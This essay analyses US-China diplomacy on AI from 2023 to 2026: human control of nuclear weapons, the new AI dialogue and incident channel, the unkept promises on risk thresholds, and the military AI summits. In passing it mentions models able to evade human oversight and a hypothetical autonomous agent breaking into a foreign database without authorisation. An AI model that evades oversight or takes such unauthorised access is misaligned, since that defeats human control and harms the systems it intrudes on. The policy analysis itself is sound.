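Neither leader had to change anything. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision on nuclear use, which covers more than the decision itself. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders decide but must never decide for them. Xi chairs the commission that controls China's nuclear weapons, and he has no obvious reason to hand that control to software.

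The statement was still a step for China. In May 2024 a State Department official had publicly asked Beijing and Moscow to match American, British and French promises on human control of nuclear weapons. That September, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 governments endorsed a document that called for such control, but China declined to join them. The Seoul document covered everything critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out, so it would have applied to early-warning software. Xi agreed only to the narrower version. He may have objected to the Seoul document's scope, or he may have preferred to make the commitment to an American president who could offer something in return.

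If the Lima statement influenced later policy, we would expect officials to have cited it, but it is hard to find anyone in either government who has. They had a good opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The last of the four points in the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concerns nuclear weapons but does not mention AI or human control. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the text contains no such pledge. Russia had not joined the Lima statement, which may explain the omission. But Trump and Xi also met without Putin that day, and neither side has reported that they repeated the Lima statement.

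### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi had tried to set up regular talks on AI. At Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023, they agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced systems, and delegations met in Geneva the following May. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the Chinese delegation came from five ministries and agencies and the Party's foreign affairs office. Brookings says the talks drifted into politics and trade because only the Americans had sent technical experts.

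The United States and China never held a second round of AI talks under Biden. Neither government announced that the talks were over, and nobody seems to have faced consequences for letting them lapse. The promise to hold talks therefore appears to have constrained the two governments very little. However, the presidents had promised only to bring experts together, and they did that once.

The next attempt came out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments to improve AI governance for the benefit of the whole international community. Bessent described a narrower purpose. Semafor quotes him as saying that the talks would develop best practices to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The specialists interviewed in DigiChina's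 *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

In September both governments published lists of what they had agreed in Washington. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports the American list, which includes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, where the same body is the seventh item, is called the "AI Dialogue", and has a next exchange that "will occur in November 2026". Both governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's list doesn't mention human control, although Xi had called for it during the visit.

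Each side also reported a commitment that the other did not. The White House said that the presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American wording, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, as saying that the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". That commitment goes well beyond exchanging views, and it does not appear on China's own list.

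Trump's remarks before and after the summit made it harder to know what he thought he had agreed to. Before it, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards, according to Al Bayan, he told reporters both that the two had discussed it at length and that they had not spent much time on it, and he said that China wanted to halt American progress.

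| Occasion | American account | Chinese account | What both sides reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | The whole commitment |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on keeping models from nonstate actors | Talks on improving the governance of AI | That there would be talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | Dialogue, incident channel and a shared term | Dialogue, incident channel and joint prevention of misuse | The dialogue and the channel |
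| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi said that AI should stay under human control | No specific commitment |

The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions is the most ambitious commitment in the table, and only Bessent reported it. The Chinese readout does quote Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*. So Chinese officials were willing to record Trump's commitments when they wanted to hold him to them. They may have left out the military agreement because it would bind their own army too, or because Trump and Xi never agreed on anything so specific.

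#### Whether the dialogue has met

Trade negotiators held the first exchange on AI under the new arrangement. On 20 September, five days before the lists came out, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met in New York to discuss tariffs. Their teams also "held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both governments then promised a "next" exchange, so they presumably counted New York as the first.

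It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes a speech Bessent gave shortly before the Shenzhen summit. He said the dialogue existed but he still "expected" to exchange best practices on testing models before release. He also said the two sides were still setting up the incident channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, and officials could count that as the exchange. There seems to be no public report of a separate session, and neither government has said whether it met the deadline.

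The two governments' new Board of Trade has a clearer record. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the board held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its agriculture working group is due to meet soon. China's Commerce Ministry announced this. The board deals with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, so exporters in both countries have reason to ask whether it has met.

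#### Words or interests

Shared interests can explain every step since Lima. Neither president wants software to start a nuclear war. By May 2026 both governments could see that models such as Mythos might help criminals attack their banks and power grids. Trump and Xi also wanted results to announce at each summit, and a dialogue on AI required them to give up less than a concession on chips would have.

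The earlier talks may have made the new ones easier to propose, since Chinese officials could present them as resuming something familiar. This influence was modest and constrained nobody. The Lima statement would count as a constraint only if one government wanted to give a machine more control over nuclear weapons and the other held it to the statement. As far as the public record shows, this has not happened, so the statement has never been tested.

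Conventional weapons are more likely to provide one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its ban on using its models in fully autonomous weapons, so some American officials evidently want to keep that option open. The Shenzhen agreement would be inconvenient for them if they took it literally. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" actions, so they could choose the narrower version and call their operation minor.

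### The same sentence since 1985

In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Biden and Putin repeated the statement in June 2021, and the five recognised nuclear powers did so together in January 2022. Less than two months later, Russia invaded Ukraine and Putin put his nuclear forces on heightened alert. That August he repeated to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that nobody could win a nuclear war. In November 2026, Putin, Trump and Xi reaffirmed the statement in Shenzhen.

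The governments that used the sentence behaved very differently over those 41 years. In the few years after 1985, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy thousands of missiles. More recently, China has roughly doubled its warhead stockpile, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Because the sentence stayed the same while governments disarmed and rearmed, it can't explain much of either change.

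The sentence has reached step three on the scale of constraint, which is repeated wording. Governments can easily repeat it because it doesn't require them to give up a weapon or define what preparing for nuclear war would mean. The three presidents also said they would hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News notes that they gave no deadline or format and did not commit to a treaty.

The sentence has been somewhat useful to critics. In 2022 Western governments quoted the January statement against Putin when he hinted at using nuclear weapons. He did not use them, but nobody can say how much the sentence contributed, because he also had to fear Western retaliation and Xi publicly objected to nuclear threats that November.

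Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control could be used in a similar way. Two governments could repeat it at every summit while giving their AI systems more and more freedom to act, as long as someone kept the authority to switch them off.

### The thresholds that ministers promised

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to meet again but to little else, so the declaration contained few commitments that a government could later break.

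Twenty-seven countries and the EU made a more specific promise at the ministers' meeting in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would work out the thresholds at which an AI model's risks would be severe if not reduced. Their examples included a model that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that could evade human oversight. They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. China attended the Seoul meeting but did not sign.

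That summer, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, asked the public for views on risk thresholds, and in the autumn the British and American testing institutes discussed the subject with companies. But governments did not agree on any thresholds at Paris, and the final statement there dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use.

Sixteen companies had also made a promise in Seoul, on the same subject and with the same deadline as the ministers. Each would publish a framework before the Paris summit setting out which risks it would find intolerable and what it would do about them. Several kept the promise at the last minute. Meta published its framework a week before the summit, Amazon published one as the summit opened, and xAI produced a draft. Others, including the Chinese signatory, missed the deadline, so the companies' record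 is mixed, though better than the ministers'.

Part of the difference probably comes from the form of the promises. Each company promised its own document, and outsiders kept lists of which companies had published. The ministers promised one joint set of proposals, so no single government was to blame if nothing appeared. The comparison is imperfect because several companies had written frameworks before Seoul and only needed to revise them. A company can also decide alone what it finds intolerable, while 27 governments have to negotiate.

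Many people criticised the Paris summit. Amodei called it a missed opportunity, and several scientists objected that the organisers had pushed safety aside. Most of the criticism was about the summit's priorities, and few critics mentioned the thresholds that governments had promised. None of those governments seems to have publicly asked the others what had happened to the promise. They had all failed to keep it, so any government that raised the matter would have had to explain its own failure. The failure therefore had no obvious consequences for them.

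Diplomats at the Helsinki review meetings had to discuss how each state had carried out an existing text. The AI summits were also scheduled in advance, but each host set a new agenda. Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment to France and announced €109 billion of it around the Paris summit, so he had little reason to spend summit time on an unfinished promise from Seoul.

About 60 governments, including China, signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, though Britain itself had done little to clarify the thresholds it had promised in Seoul. The fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its reputation as a leader in AI safety, which it had earned largely by hosting the Bletchley summit.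 There is no sign that Britain lost any influence it cared about by refusing to sign.

A year later, in New Delhi, both governments and more than 80 others endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures. An American official told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. So Washington probably objected in Paris to the statement's contents, or to how signing it would look, rather than to summit declarations in general.

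The two things that have lasted from Bletchley are a panel of scientists and a network of government testing institutes. The panel, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes an international report on AI safety, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. Both the panel and the network belong at step four, a body or procedure that outlives the statement. However, the panel's job is to assess the evidence on risk, not to say which governments have kept their promises.

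### Military summits and missing signatures

Support for joint statements has fallen over a separate series of summits on military AI. In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. The United States endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

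The non-binding principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, and testing. Two great powers declined to sign. This is some evidence that they expected a signature to cause them trouble later, since a government that thought such words had no effect could have signed and ignored them. The evidence is not strong, because the Trump administration dislikes multilateral texts in general and may have refused in order to please its supporters.

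Nine months later, Bessent announced that Trump had agreed with Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions. This appears to go further than the principles the US had turned down. Trump may have been willing to make the promise to Xi but not to a conference, or he may have found it easier to make because neither side published it. An ally could test which explanation is right by asking the US to put Bessent's statement in writing.

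### Scoring the conditions for entrapment

Schimmelfennig's theory of rhetorical entrapment has four conditions, and the AI talks between the United States and China meet them only in part.

| Condition | Evidence from the talks in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong shared values | Little beyond a wish to avoid disaster | Not met |
| Frequent meetings over a long period | Three meetings between the presidents since May, with a fourth due in December | Partly met |
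| An issue that touches the community's purpose | AI incidents could upset the relationship, but each side also wants to win the race | Partly met |
| A clear and legitimate norm | No agreed meaning of "human control" or "AI incident" | Not met |

Xi loses little in Washington if American officials call him a hypocrite, since many of them already assume he is one. A French minister in the 1990s, by contrast, could lose standing among colleagues who believed in a united Europe. Third parties might care more, as Krebs and Jackson would expect, but the US and China are courting different ones. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in July. Those countries are more likely to hold Beijing to its promises of training and access.

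Trump and Xi meet far more often than Biden and Xi did. They met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet in Miami in mid-December. A leader who contradicts himself in September has to face the other in November. But the theory also requires the relationship to last, and this one depends heavily on the two men. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." That comes close to saying that the next president will owe Xi nothing. The Geneva talks had ended by the time Biden left office.

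Both governments say they are building a relationship of "strategic stability", and an AI system that shut down the other side's hospitals or power stations would endanger it. These high stakes give each government a reason to watch what the other does, but they also raise the gain from breaking a promise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He told a panel that September's limited results may be near the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA.

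Beijing can also invoke a competing norm. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, China's list put "respect" before these, and Wang Yi explained that respect covers each side's sovereignty, social system and core interests. If American officials ask how China supervises its AI companies, Chinese officials can reply that the question is disrespectful. Soviet diplomats used the principle of non-intervention in the same way after Helsinki.

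With these scores, the theory would not predict entrapment. Ordinary audience costs and leverage could still have some effect. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so for now each government wants something the other can withhold.

### A date, a definition and a responsible office

The September lists include a deadline but don't schedule a review. Officials could meet the deadline just by exchanging views, and they didn't have to publish anything afterwards, so it is hard for a senator or a journalist to show that they missed it. If the two governments promised to publish a joint summary by a given day, listing which earlier commitments each had carried out, outsiders could see a failure, and officials inside each government would have a reason to finish the work in time.

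The two governments have not yet defined an incident, and the specialists who spoke to VOA would define one differently. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks.

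The choice would decide what each government had to admit. Suppose an American company's agent broke into a Chinese research database, copied some files and damaged nothing. Triolo's rule would require Washington to report it, but Chan's would probably let it keep quiet. With no rule, Washington can decide afterwards that nothing serious happened. A definition would let Beijing point to a particular break-in and say Washington had failed to report it. Governments may be avoiding a definition for that reason, although technical difficulty could also explain the delay.

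It also matters who answers the channel. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. A line that leaders can ignore may fail in a crisis. An office with its own technical staff, a duty to acknowledge each warning and a log of the exchanges would be harder to ignore, and the log would show who had ignored a warning. Triolo thinks existing AI safety institutes could fill this role, but adds that a channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. China's safety association has no staff of its own, so Beijing would have to create a new body or give the task to a regulator.

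The talks are now run by officials who mainly handle trade. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs, whereas Bessent now speaks for it. This could help, because he and He Lifeng meet often and have concessions to exchange. It could also mean that the AI dialogue stops whenever the tariff talks do. If the dialogue had a separate office with its own calendar, either president could still end it, but he would have to close the office, which would be noticed.
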